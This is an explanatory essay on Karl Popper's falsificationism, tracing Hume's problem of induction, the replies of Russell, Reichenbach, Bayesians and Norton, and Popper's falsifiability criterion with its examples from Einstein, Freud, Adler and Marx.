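# Popper's Falsificationism: Induction, Testing, and Trust in Predictive Theories

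## The problem of induction before Popper

Falsificationism is the theory that scientists guess at general laws, deduce predictions from them and throw out the laws whose predictions fail, rather than building up laws from observations. Karl Popper (1902–1994), who proposed it, was a philosopher from Vienna who taught in New Zealand from 1937 and at the London School of Economics from 1946, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He set out the theory in German in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) and in English in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959).

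In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. This matters in practice because people trust theories about bridges that no one has built yet and patients no one has treated. Popper, responding to Hume, accepted that the problem has no solution and argued that science does not need one. The main rival view, Bayesian confirmation, assigns probabilities to theories and updates them as evidence comes in.

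### Deduction and induction

A deduction is an inference whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. For example, from the premises that all swans are white and that the bird on the lake is a swan, it follows that the bird on the lake is white. Anyone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion contradicts themselves. However, the conclusion contains no information that was not already in the premises.

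Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved cases or to a general law, where the conclusion goes beyond the premises. For example, someone might infer that all swans are white because every swan examined in Europe is white. The premise was true, but the conclusion was false because Australia has black swans.

"All swans are white" is a universal statement, a statement about every case of a kind, at all places and times. Laws of nature have this form. "The bird on this lake is black" is a singular statement, about one thing at one place and time. No list of singular statements, however long, entails a universal statement, because the next case may always break the pattern. A single one can contradict it, though, and the rule of deduction at work when it does is called modus tollens:

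If H is true, then O is true.
O is false.
Therefore H is false.

Nothing similar holds when the prediction O comes true. In a textbook chapter, Earman and Salmon illustrate this with Boyle's law, which states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant at a constant temperature. If a gas fills one cubic foot at a pressure of one atmosphere, the law predicts that it will fill half a cubic foot at two atmospheres, and the experimenter finds that it does. But those two measurements also fit a straight line, which would give the gas no volume at all at three atmospheres. A third measurement, at three atmospheres, gives a third of a cubic foot and rules out the straight line. Yet infinitely many other curves pass through all three points and give different volumes from Boyle's law at a fourth pressure.

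### Hume's argument

Hume published his argument in 1739 and shortened it in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). His example is bread. The bread he ate in the past nourished him, and he expects the same of the next loaf. He wants to know by what reasoning he gets from the past loaves to the next one. Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lays the argument out as numbered premises. Slightly condensed, they are these:

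1. Whoever infers that the next loaf will nourish, because past loaves did, assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. An argument for that assumption must be either a demonstration, which proceeds by pure reasoning as geometry does, or an argument from experience.
3. A demonstration can establish only what it would be a contradiction to deny.
4. It is no contradiction to deny that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume asks the reader to picture something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire. The picture is strange, and it is perfectly coherent.
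5. Every argument from experience to something unobserved already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
6. An argument that assumes what it is meant to prove proves nothing.

Neither kind of argument, therefore, can show that the new loaf will resemble the old ones, so no chain of reasoning leads from the old loaves to the new one.

Induction's past success cannot justify relying on it without circularity. Induction has given people vaccines and accurate tide tables, but concluding that it will keep working is itself an argument from past cases to future ones, which is the kind of argument in dispute. Wesley Salmon illustrates this circularity in his essay *The Problem of Induction* with a crystal gazer who defends his method by looking into his crystal ball. The ball shows a fine future for crystal gazing and a run of bad luck for science. Someone who uses induction to justify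 induction cannot consistently reject this defense for being circular.

Salmon thinks that proving nature is uniform would not solve the problem of induction, and he seems to be right. Nature is plainly not uniform in every respect, so such a principle could guarantee at most that some regularities will last, without identifying which ones. Salmon notes that in any American election, someone can find a precinct that has always voted for the winning presidential candidate. No sensible person would bet much on that regularity, even though it has no exceptions. Windows also break when people throw bricks at them, and that regularity is worth betting on. An inductive reasoner has to tell the two apart, and knowing that nature is uniform would not help.

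There is a more technical dispute about whether all inductions share one assumption. Henderson reports the view of several philosophers that each induction rests on some assumption of its own, about bread in one case and planets in another. If so, Hume was wrong to find a circle. What remains is a regress, in which each assumption needs support from a further induction, which has an assumption of its own. Philosophers disagree about how much of an improvement this is. (Popper himself preferred to state the problem as a regress.)

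Hume's argument also applies to theories that are not reached by simply counting instances, such as loaves or swans. Physicists checked Newton's law of gravitation by deducing its consequences for the orbit of Mars, the tides and the swing of a pendulum, and then testing those consequences. They did not arrive at the law by measuring the force between one pair of bodies after another. Salmon points out that the law still covers far more than anyone has checked. If the checks are meant to give a reason to believe the law, the inference from them to the law is an induction, and Hume's premises apply to it unchanged.

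Hume accepted everyday expectations in practice, such as the expectation that bread will nourish us. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote, but he was curious about it as a philosopher. He explained that people form such expectations out of habit. Some recent scholars think he was doing psychology, describing how the mind moves from past to future without judging whether it should. Most readers have taken him for a sceptic about induction, and Popper responded to him on that reading.

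### Russell and Reichenbach

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought that Hume had shown a problem with induction. Bertrand Russell did much to change that when he restated the argument, without mentioning Hume, in his popular book *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By the time Popper began to write, around 1930, there were two well-known ways to accept Hume's argument and still keep induction, though both reached their final form only after *Logik der Forschung* appeared.

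Russell dealt with the problem by assuming something about the world. In 1912 he proposed an inductive principle that if A and B have occurred together often enough, and never apart, they will almost certainly occur together next time. Experience cannot prove the principle, he said, so people must either accept it "on the ground of its intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for their expectations about the future. In *Human Knowledge* (1948) he replaced it with five postulates. One holds that events often form causal lines, series in which one or two members allow inferences about the rest. Another rules out action at a distance. A third, on analogy, holds that if there is reason to think that A causes B, and someone observes A where nobody could observe B, then B is probably present.

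Russell had no grounds to offer for the postulates, and he agreed that experience cannot make them even probable. Salmon, quoted by Henderson, objects that admitting postulates nobody can justify makes scientific method "a matter of faith" and lets people with other faiths adopt other postulates. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, adds that the postulates probably just reflect the physics of their day. For example, a ban on action at a distance suited nineteenth-century field theories but is hard to reconcile with quantum mechanics.

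Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of physics, wanted to avoid such assumptions. According to Pincock (2021), in *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*, Russell thought a realist about science had to accept some principles with a basis outside experience, while Reichenbach tried to stay an empiricist by resting knowledge on decisions, which he called posits. A posit is a bet in which one treats a statement as true for the purpose of acting, without claiming to know that it is even likely.

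Reichenbach argued that we have nothing to lose by using induction, because it will succeed if any method does. If nature is regular enough for prediction, induction will work in the end, while crystal gazing may or may not. If nature is so disorderly that induction fails, crystal gazing must fail too. If the gazer's predictions kept coming true, that success would itself be a regularity, and an inductive reasoner could notice it and start trusting the gazer, so induction would not have failed.

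If m of the first n balls drawn from an urn are white, Reichenbach's rule is to posit that the long-run proportion of white balls is m/n, and to correct the posit as n grows. If the proportion tends to some limit p, then by the definition of a limit, for any margin of error, however small, the posits eventually stay within that margin of p. If the proportion has no limit, no rule could find one.

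Salmon considered this the most promising reply to Hume, but he pointed out that the same reasoning justifies far too many rules. Suppose that 90 of the first 100 balls are white. Reichenbach's rule gives 0.9 as the long-run proportion of white balls. A perverse rule could subtract 80/n from the observed proportion, with a minimum of zero, and after 100 draws it gives 0.1. After 8,000 draws the two rules differ by only 0.01, and they converge on the same limit, so Reichenbach's guarantee covers the perverse rule just as well. Reichenbach replied that his own rule is simpler to handle. That is true, but it is no reason to think his rule more accurate over the next hundred draws, and people only ever act on predictions about finite runs like that one.

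The claim that the inductive reasoner has nothing to lose is also doubtful. Reichenbach compared the reasoner to a man fishing in unknown waters, who may as well cast his net. Norton objects that the man loses something if fishing keeps him from finding food elsewhere.

### Conditional probability and Bayes's theorem

Another reply to Hume is that he asked too much of induction. Perhaps induction can show that the next ball will probably be white, but not that it certainly will be. Understanding this reply requires a little probability theory.

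The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability of A given that B is true. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the probability that both are true is therefore P(E|H) × P(H), and it is equally P(H|E) × P(E). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes's theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes:

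P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, its probability before anyone takes the evidence into account, and P(H|E) is its posterior probability, the one it has afterwards. P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true:

P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not-H) × P(not-H)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and fills an urn with only white balls if it lands heads, or with equal numbers of white and black balls if it lands tails. Let H be the hypothesis that all the balls are white. Its prior is 0.5. If you draw a white ball, that result was certain if H is true, so P(E|H) = 1, and had a probability of 0.5 if H is false. So P(E) = 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the posterior is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If you put the ball back and draw again, 0.67 becomes the prior. A second white ball raises the probability of H to 0.8, and after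 ten white balls it is about 0.999. A black ball at any stage reduces it to zero because P(E|H) is then zero, so modus tollens reappears here as an extreme case of Bayes' theorem.

The arithmetic is pure deduction, but the result depends on inputs that the arithmetic doesn't justify. If the hypothesis had started at 0.01, the first white ball would have raised it only to about 0.02. The coin toss fixed the prior in this example, but no comparable procedure fixes a prior for the laws of nature. The calculation also assumes that the contents of the urn stay the same from one draw to the next, and Hume said nobody could justify an assumption of that sort. Henderson concludes that assumptions about the world may enter an induction through the prior. If so, the theorem makes Hume's problem easier to state without solving it.

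Because the prior multiplies everything else in the formula's numerator, a hypothesis with a prior of zero will still have a probability of zero whatever anyone observes. This matters especially for universal laws. Earman and Salmon suggest reading Russell's postulates as an attempt to settle which universal hypotheses deserve a prior above zero.

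## Popper's argument that science does without induction

Russell and Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and looked for a way to keep induction. Popper accepted it too, but concluded that science must work without induction. To make that case, he had to show that nobody can justify induction, even in a weakened form, and that scientists can learn from experience without it.

### The regress of principles

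Adding the right premise turns an induction into a valid deduction. For example, the inference from Europe's white swans to the claim that all swans are white is valid if we add the premise that whatever is true of every examined member of a kind is true of all its members, provided enough have been examined. Popper (1959) calls such a premise a principle of induction, and opens *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* by asking how anyone could know one to be true.

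The principle of induction cannot be a truth of logic, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it will not", because adding a truth of logic to an invalid argument never makes the argument valid. If the principle were a truth of logic, the inference from observed white swans to "all swans are white" would have been valid without it, but the black swans of Australia show that the inference was invalid.

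People can't learn the principle of induction from experience without another induction, because the principle is a universal statement and experience offers only particular occasions on which it worked. That further induction needs its own principle, this time about principles of induction. In notes from the early 1930s, Popper described the resulting hierarchy. Laws of nature rest on a first-order principle about laws, which rests on a second-order principle about first-order principles, and so on. Because the hierarchy never ends, no level ever gets any support.

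Hume's version of the difficulty was circular. Norton, who quotes these notes, explains why Popper replaced the circle with a ladder. Russell had shown that sentences that refer to themselves, such as "this sentence is false", can produce contradictions, and he had designed a logical language that excludes such sentences. Popper worried that critics would dismiss the charge of circularity as another problem caused by self-reference. On the ladder, the difficulty remains even though no principle refers to itself.

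That leaves the possibility of knowing the principle a priori, without relying on experience. Immanuel Kant held that people know in this way that every event has a cause. Popper at first says only that he does not think Kant succeeded. He gives his reason much later, in section 79, where he objects that an a priori principle of induction would be a claim about the world that no observation could ever count against. This will trouble empiricists, who think that only experience can settle what the world is like, but it need not trouble everyone. Russell ended up accepting postulates that experience cannot make even probable, and the regress does not show that he contradicted himself. It does show that a defender of induction has to accept some postulate of this kind.

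Hume's regress leaves people without an argument for induction, but it does not give them an argument against it, as de Grefte points out in *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*. Nature may still be uniform, and most inductions may come out right. Some philosophers, called externalists, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. De Grefte argues that Hume's problem does not arise for them. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, replies that a process that has been reliable so far may not stay reliable, and that people who cannot identify the process cannot check it. His reply seems right for anyone who has to decide whether to trust a particular prediction, because they want a reason to trust it, and hearing that it may be trustworthy anyway does not give them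 one.

### A falsifiable principle of induction

Section 79 contains a quicker argument, aimed at anyone who would treat the principle of induction as an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Suppose that someone derives a theory T from the principle together with reports of observations, and that T later turns out to be false. By modus tollens at least one of the premises was false as well:

If the principle and the reports are all true, then T is true.
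T is false.
The reports are true.
Therefore the principle is false.

In the swan example, the European naturalists were right that their birds were white. If the principle in the last section led from that observation to a false conclusion, the principle is false. Popper adds that the same thing would happen with every advance of science, because an advance often means finding that an accepted theory is false. A defender could make the principle unfalsifiable to protect it, but it would then again be a claim about the world that no observation can test.

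The third line of the argument is an assumption, which Popper states in a footnote, that the observations are sound and other people can reproduce them. That is reasonable in most cases. A bigger limitation is that the argument works only against principles strong enough to guarantee their conclusions. Defenders of induction can retreat to a weaker principle, such as that an experiment which has given the same result many times will give it again. Popper puts his opponents' case well. They say that old experiments never suddenly start to give new results. Instead, a new experiment contradicts an old theory, which usually remains a good approximation in the cases where it had worked before. So the fall of a theory does not refute the weaker principle. The regress still applies to it, however, because the only evidence that experiments will keep giving the same results is that they have done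 so in the past.

### Retreating to probability

The more common defence of induction is that it makes theories probable, though not certain. Popper answers this in section 81, using Schrödinger's wave mechanics of the 1920s as his example. Suppose a physicist calls the theory probable, meaning that it will probably remain acceptable. This is a further claim about the world that goes beyond all the observations made so far, so she has to justify it too. If she holds the claim to be true, she is asserting something that experience has not established. If she holds it to be only probable, she has made another claim that needs justifying in the same way. Popper later learned that Hume had made much the same point in an anonymous pamphlet of 1740.

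A good reply is that a conditional probability such as P(S|E), the probability of Schrödinger's theory S given the evidence E, can be purely mathematical. In the urn example, the posterior of 0.67 followed from the coin toss and the white ball by arithmetic alone, and arithmetic needs no further induction to support it.

Popper grants this in a footnote that he added for the English edition, and argues that it does not help. The physicist wants to drop the words "given the evidence" and say how far the theory deserves acceptance today. To do so she needs a rule that takes her from P(S|E) = r, where E is all the evidence now available, to the verdict that the theory has probability r today. She may treat the rule as a definition of "probability today", but then the number has no bearing on which theories to accept. If the number is to measure how acceptable the theory is, the rule is a substantive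 principle of induction, and she has to defend it like any other. (Popper also thinks that the rule is false, because he holds that the probability of every universal law is zero.)

This seems correct as an answer to people who expect probability to solve Hume's problem. It fits Henderson's observation that assumptions about the world can enter through the prior. But a Bayesian can concede Popper's whole argument and still make the more modest claim that the theorem keeps a person's opinions consistent with one another as evidence comes in.

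Popper asks whether the argument also works against him, since he too judges theories when he calls one "corroborated" for having stood up to severe tests. He answers that this verdict reports the logical relation between the theory and the results scientists have accepted up to a certain date. Anyone can derive it from the theory and those results, so it needs no principle of induction. The verdict also contains no forecast, and Salmon later based his main objection to Popper on this.

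### Conjecture and test

Popper first separates two questions that older writers on induction had treated as one, namely how a scientist comes to think of a theory and whether the theory stands up. He assigns the first to psychology and the second to logic, and the second arises only once somebody has proposed the theory. He doubts that there is any logical method for having new ideas, and he quotes Einstein, who said that no logical path leads to the most general laws and that physicists reach them by intuition. A theory may come from a dream or from years of studying tables of data, and its origin doesn't count for or against it. So even if scientists reach some of their ideas by generalising from cases, they don't need to justify that step, because they don't offer it as a reason to accept the result.

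Testing comes next, and it uses only deduction. Scientists check that the theory's consequences do not contradict one another and that the theory is empirical rather than a disguised truth of logic. They also ask whether it would be an advance on existing theories if it survived testing. Then they deduce predictions from it, with the help of other accepted statements, and pick out those that the current theory does not yield or, better still, contradicts. If experiments bear these predictions out, the theory passes for the time being, but if a prediction fails, the theory is falsified.

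According to Norton, Popper took this pattern from Einstein. Einstein's 1916 survey of general relativity, his theory of gravity, ended with three consequences that astronomers could check. One was that the sun bends starlight passing close to it, and eclipse expeditions measured this bending in 1919. Popper told an interviewer in 1967 that he had mainly made explicit what was implicit in Einstein's work.

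The scheme depends on the asymmetry illustrated by the swans. Singular statements can contradict a universal statement but never entail one. Popper notes that refutation by a counterexample is the only strictly deductive inference that runs in the "inductive direction", from singular statements to universal ones, and its conclusion is always that a universal statement is false.

Popper thinks this solves Hume's problem, which he describes as a clash between the empiricist belief that experience alone can decide whether a scientific statement is true or false and Hume's finding that experience can never establish a law. The two conflict only if experience must be able to prove a scientific statement if it is true and refute it if it is false. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics, kept that requirement and concluded that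 laws of nature are not really statements but instructions for forming statements. Popper gave up the requirement instead. He held that a law is a real statement, true or false, which experience can refute but never prove.

The asymmetry holds only for universal statements. It is reversed for statements that something exists, since one sighting proves that there are black swans but no number of failed searches refutes the claim. Laws that give probabilities fit neither pattern. If a law gives a coin an even chance of landing heads, a thousand heads in a row is very improbable but does not contradict the law. Popper admits this, and says that such laws become testable only when scientists adopt a rule about which results count as refutations. Rejecting false theories also does not leave scientists with the true one. Popper remarks that nothing is easier than to construct any number of theories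 that agree with all the accepted observations, as the many curves through the measurements of Boyle's law showed.

Norton objects that scientists do not work like this. He cites the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which grades its findings on a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Popper had already declined to argue about how physicists actually proceed. He offers his method as a proposal, and recommends it because it is consistent and avoids the difficulties of induction. That is a fair answer, but it supports only the claim that science could do without induction. Popper's flat statement that "there is no such thing as induction" would need evidence about what scientists do.

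### The uniformity of nature as a rule of method

One could still object that testing itself assumes that nature is uniform, since physicists do not repeat last year's experiments every morning in case the results have changed. Popper says that this objection expresses a "metaphysical faith" in regularities. He concedes that he shares this faith and that practical action is hardly conceivable without it, but he declines to argue for or against it. He replaces it with a rule about what scientists should look for.

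Popper asks the reader to suppose that the sun does not rise tomorrow and that scientists survive to study the matter. They would look for new laws from which both the missing sunrise and all the earlier sunrises follow, rather than conclude that the old laws had held until that day and then stopped. Popper concludes that it is a mistake to assert that the regularities of nature never change, since nobody can argue for or against that claim. Instead, physicists refuse to call anything a law of nature unless it applies at every place and time, which makes the uniformity of nature part of the definition of a law.

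Replacing the principle with a rule avoids the regress, because a rule is neither true nor false and so needs no supporting evidence. But the rule does less than the principle. A physicist could follow it in a world without lasting regularities and would never find a law. The rule gives no reason to think that our world is different, or that the laws physicists accept today will hold tomorrow. An engineer who relies on the theory of elasticity to build a bridge needs such a reason, even if a scientist who only proposes and tests theories may not. So far, Popper has offered the engineer only the faith that he declined to defend.

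### Reichenbach's reply

Reichenbach reviewed Popper's book in 1935 and called its results "completely untenable". His general complaint was that Popper used logical concepts without thinking through how they apply to real cases. The review later appeared in English in *Induction and probability* (Reichenbach 1978). Norton summarises two of Reichenbach's specific objections.

One of them concerns refutation. Modus tollens requires the premise that the prediction failed, and nobody knows that for certain. Instruments drift and observers make mistakes, so the report of a failure is at best highly probable, and Reichenbach concluded that the refutation is only probable too. If a theory T entails a prediction O, then T cannot be more probable than O, since O is true whenever T is. Suppose a laboratory reports that O failed, and the report has a 0.95 probability of being correct. Then O has a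 probability of 0.05 and T has at most 0.05, which counts against the theory but does not disprove it. The figure of 0.95 also presumably comes from the past record of similar instruments and observers, which makes it the result of an induction.

A famous case from the 1920s shows that this matters. Einstein's special theory of relativity rules out an "ether wind", a measurable effect of the earth's motion through the medium once thought to carry light. In 1925 Dayton Miller, then president of the American Physical Society, announced that he had detected one. Einstein agreed that the theory could not survive if the result held up. He also wrote that there was practically no chance that Miller was right, and he advised his readers to bet against him. Popper admired Einstein's readiness to give up the theory. Norton thinks the concession was rather empty, since Einstein was sure he would never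 have to act on it. Later experiments found no ether wind, and physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error.

Popper's book offers a partial answer. The reports that scientists use to refute theories are what he calls basic statements, each of which states that a particular observable event occurs at a particular place and time. Popper holds that scientists accept basic statements by decision, much as a jury decides on a verdict, and may reopen the question later. Experience can prompt the decision, he says, but can no more justify it than thumping the table can. If acceptance rested on decision alone, physicists would have had no better reason to reject Miller's result than to accept it. Popper's best defence is that a basic statement can itself be tested, and the physicists did test Miller's by looking for the effect again. He also insists that a single odd reading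 has no scientific significance unless its discoverer can tell others how to reproduce it. But the claim that an effect is reproducible covers experiments that nobody has done yet. Popper treats that claim as another conjecture open to refutation, whereas Reichenbach would call it an induction.

Reichenbach seems to be right that no refutation is entirely deductive. Scientists also need other assumptions to deduce the prediction, which creates further difficulties. Part of the asymmetry survives his objection, because anyone who accepts the report of a counterexample must still give up the law.

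Reichenbach's other objection concerns how scientists choose which theories to test. A refuted theory has endless possible replacements, most of them hopeless, and scientists pick the ones that look promising. Reichenbach took this to be a judgement of probability. Popper's position is stronger here, because a scientist can have many reasons for trying a theory before its rivals, including that it would be easy to refute, without thinking it likely to be true.

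### Norton's material theory of induction

Norton is a philosopher and historian of physics at the University of Pittsburgh. In his 2026 chapter on Popper, he argues that Russell, Reichenbach and Popper all went wrong before the regress begins, by assuming that if there are good inductions, some universal rule must make them good. Norton denies that there is any such rule. On his material theory of induction, an induction is good because of a fact about its particular subject, and different inductions depend on different facts.

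De Grefte explains the idea with Norton's example of two inferences. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good, because it is supported by a fact of chemistry, that samples of an element generally share their physical properties. No such fact holds for wax. Even a good induction carries some risk, since there are exceptions such as sulphur, which comes in several forms with different melting points.

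In his chapter, Norton applies the theory to Charles Darwin. *On the Origin of Species* begins with pigeon breeders, who produce new traits in later generations by choosing which birds will breed. Darwin inferred by analogy that selection also occurs in the wild, where food and other resources are scarce, and produces populations better adapted to their surroundings. Philosophers have tried to state a general rule for arguments by analogy. The simplest is that if two things are alike in some respects, they are probably alike in others. That rule is useless because any two things are alike in some respects, and Norton argues that the more elaborate versions fail as well.

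He says Darwin's inference is good because of two facts about animals. Wild animals, like domestic pigeons, pass on traits to their offspring, and both a breeder's choices and natural conditions can affect whether animals with a given trait survive. If wild animals did not pass on their traits, the pigeons would be no evidence about them, however closely the two resembled each other in other ways.

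If no universal principle underlies all inductions, there is no such principle to justify, and Popper's regress of justifications never starts. Norton says that this dissolves the problem of induction.

### Whether the regress returns

An obvious worry is that this only moves the problem. Darwin's inference depends on the general claim that wild animals inherit traits. People learned this by observing some animals and not others, so it must also depend on an induction, which needs a further fact to support it. Norton reports a sharp version of this worry from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Just before anyone made the first successful induction, people knew only what they had observed and what followed from it by deduction. On the material theory, they needed a general fact to get any further, and they had none.

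Norton gives two answers. The first is that scientists can provisionally assume that the fact they need is true and use it to draw inferences, but they must later find evidence for it. If they never find any, they must give up the inferences.

Norton's second answer is that support in a mature science runs in every direction, as the stones of an arch hold one another up. In an earlier paper, he traced the objection to "hierarchical empiricism", the view that each claim gets its support from claims of one particular level. He illustrates mutual support with the claim that a perpetual motion machine is impossible, which depends on the conservation of energy. When Hermann von Helmholtz defended conservation in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, he discussed falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric batteries, each of which had been studied in its own experiments.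 Later physics connected the results more closely. Einstein's equation E = mc² identifies mass with energy, so evidence for the conservation of either now supports the conservation of the other. Tracing the support for any one claim leads to more ordinary science, never to a general principle about other principles.

Norton admits that such a network contains circles. He thinks a circle is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the facts undetermined. The crystal gazer's circle is harmful because it is so small that any method could defend itself in the same way. A large network tied to experiments at thousands of points allows far less freedom.

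Norton seems to have answered Popper. The regress in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* runs through ever more general principles of induction, and no such regress arises among particular facts like those about pigeons and batteries. It is less clear that he has answered Hume. Every experiment in the network took place in the past, and the whole network is consistent with bismuth melting at a different temperature from tomorrow. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who held a similar view in 1988, concluded that Hume's argument was faulty but that his scepticism stood. Sober agreed that observations support a hypothesis only with the help of background theories, and he could find no stage at which observations alone support such a theory. Norton replies that Sober was still thinking of a hierarchy with observations at the bottom. But even if the parts of the network support one another, we can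 still ask of the whole why past experiments are any guide to future ones.

De Grefte accepts that the material theory dissolves the problem, but suspects that it does so only because it is externalist. If the inference about bismuth is good because elements are in fact uniform, then it is good whether or not anybody knows that they are. Norton answers that his theory is about which statements support which others, not about what people know or believe. This position is consistent, but someone who has to work with a new material needs to know whether it is like bismuth or like wax, and the theory leaves that to further investigation.

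Norton's guesses are also closer to Popper's conjectures than his criticism of Popper suggests. In both accounts, scientists propose general claims before they have evidence for them, then look for evidence against them. Norton holds that if they find none, a claim can have enough inductive support to rely on, while for Popper it has passed its tests but remains a conjecture.

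## Falsifiability as the mark of an empirical theory

Popper proposed that a theory is empirical if some possible observation would contradict it. This was his solution to what he called the problem of demarcation, the task of separating empirical science from logic, mathematics and metaphysics. The traditional solution is that scientists reach their theories by induction. Popper rejected induction and let scientists guess freely. He expected critics to say that this removed the barrier between science and speculation, and he considered this the most serious objection to his view. He replied that induction had never been a good barrier, because astrologers can also cite a vast number of horoscopes and biographies that seem to support their claims.

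### Potential falsifiers

Popper's exact definition of falsifiability uses basic statements, which describe particular observable events. He includes every such statement that does not contradict itself, whether or not it is true or anyone has accepted it. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one basic statement and permits at least one other. The statements it contradicts are its potential falsifiers.

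"All swans are white" is falsifiable because it contradicts "there is a black swan on this lake now". The second statement may well be false, and the law would be just as falsifiable if no black swan had ever lived. The law also does not imply that the statements it permits are true. Popper's example is the claim that all planets move in circles. Any three positions of a planet lie on some circle, unless they fall in a straight line, so three sightings will almost always agree with the claim, but a fourth may contradict it.

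"It will rain here tomorrow or it will not" is not falsifiable because it contradicts no basic statement. A self-contradictory theory has the opposite defect of ruling out every basic statement, because everything follows from a contradiction, including the denial of each basic statement.

Popper also considered calling a theory empirical if people can use it to deduce singular statements that they could not deduce without it. He rejected this because some metaphysics would pass. From "every event has a cause" and "a catastrophe is happening here" it follows that this catastrophe has a cause, which does not follow from the second premise alone. The proposal works only if the new conclusion has to be a basic statement, and it then amounts to falsifiability. Let T be a theory and let b1 and b2 be basic statements:

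b1 does not entail b2.
T and b1 together entail b2.
Therefore T contradicts "b1 and not-b2".

If T is the law about swans, b1 is "this bird is a swan" and b2 is "this bird is white", then the potential falsifier is "this bird is a swan and is not white". The first line guarantees that the potential falsifier does not contradict itself. So a theory that yields new predictions about observable events always has potential falsifiers, the cases where those predictions fail.

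### Statements that something exists

"There is a white raven somewhere" has no potential falsifiers, since no list of failed searches contradicts it. Only the universal statement that no raven anywhere is white contradicts it, and universal statements are not basic statements. Popper therefore classes the claim as metaphysical, even though a single white raven would prove it true.

A law of nature denies that a certain kind of thing exists. The law of conservation of energy, for example, implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. Popper compares laws to prohibitions, since one violation is enough to refute them.

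Popper calls an existential statement, such as the claim about the raven, metaphysical only if it is taken in isolation and names no place or time. The claim that there is a white raven in the New York zoo today is not metaphysical, because anyone can check it. The label still sounds odd, since chemists have often searched for elements that they merely believed to exist. Popper answers with the case of hafnium, element 72. All attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The claim that hafnium exists was then part of a theory that observations could contradict.

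### Falsifiability, truth and meaning

A falsifiable theory may be true. A theory is falsifiable if some possible basic statement would contradict it, even if no one has tested it yet. It is falsified only when scientists have accepted basic statements that contradict it.

Falsifiability is not a test of meaning either. The Vienna Circle held that a statement has meaning only if there is some way to establish that it is true. Friedrich Waismann, one of its members, put it as "the meaning of a statement is the method of its verification". This rule made the laws of physics as meaningless as metaphysics, since nobody can verify a law of nature, but it counted "unicorns exist" as meaningful because a single unicorn would verify it. Rudolf Carnap, another member, later granted in *Testability and Meaning* that complete verification is impossible, and he replaced verification with gradually increasing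 confirmation.

Popper wrote that falsifiability draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it", and he protested for decades against the many readers who took it as a better test of meaning. He thought metaphysics could be true and that some of it had helped science. Ancient speculation about atoms, for example, was untestable but eventually led to a testable theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another of his examples, Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun, which at first yielded no predictions that could have refuted it but which astronomers later found ways to test.

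Popper proposed his criterion as a convention, not as a discovery about where science really ends, and asked people to judge it by how well it clears up problems in the theory of knowledge. A critic can therefore object that it draws the line in an unhelpful place, but cannot refute it just by showing that people use the word "science" differently.

### Einstein, Marx, Freud and Adler

In a 1953 Cambridge lecture published in *Science*, Popper (1962) traces the criterion to Vienna in 1919, where he was comparing four theories his fellow students admired. One was Einstein's theory of gravity, which astronomers could have refuted at that year's eclipse if they had clearly failed to find the bending of starlight.

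The psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler seemed to fit whatever happened. Popper had done social work with Adler among poor children in Vienna, and he once told Adler about a case that did not seem to him particularly Adlerian. Adler immediately explained it in terms of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would now presumably add this case to that experience.

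Popper illustrates the problem with two imaginary men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of an instinct towards something worthwhile. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since neither theory rules out either act, Popper concludes that the acts are not evidence for the theories. He did not think Freud and Adler were simply wrong, and he expected some of their ideas to become part of a testable psychology one day.

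He judged Marxism differently. On his reading, Marx had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that common ownership would replace it, starting in the most developed economies. These predictions were testable, and Popper thought events had refuted them, since the first communist revolutions came in relatively undeveloped countries. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the events to make them agree. For example, they could blame counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism without identifying specific acts or predicting anything new. Popper concluded that they had saved the theory by making it unfalsifiable. Defenders of Marx dispute Popper's reading. Hudelson, for example, argues that Marx did not hold many of the views about history that Popper attributed to him.

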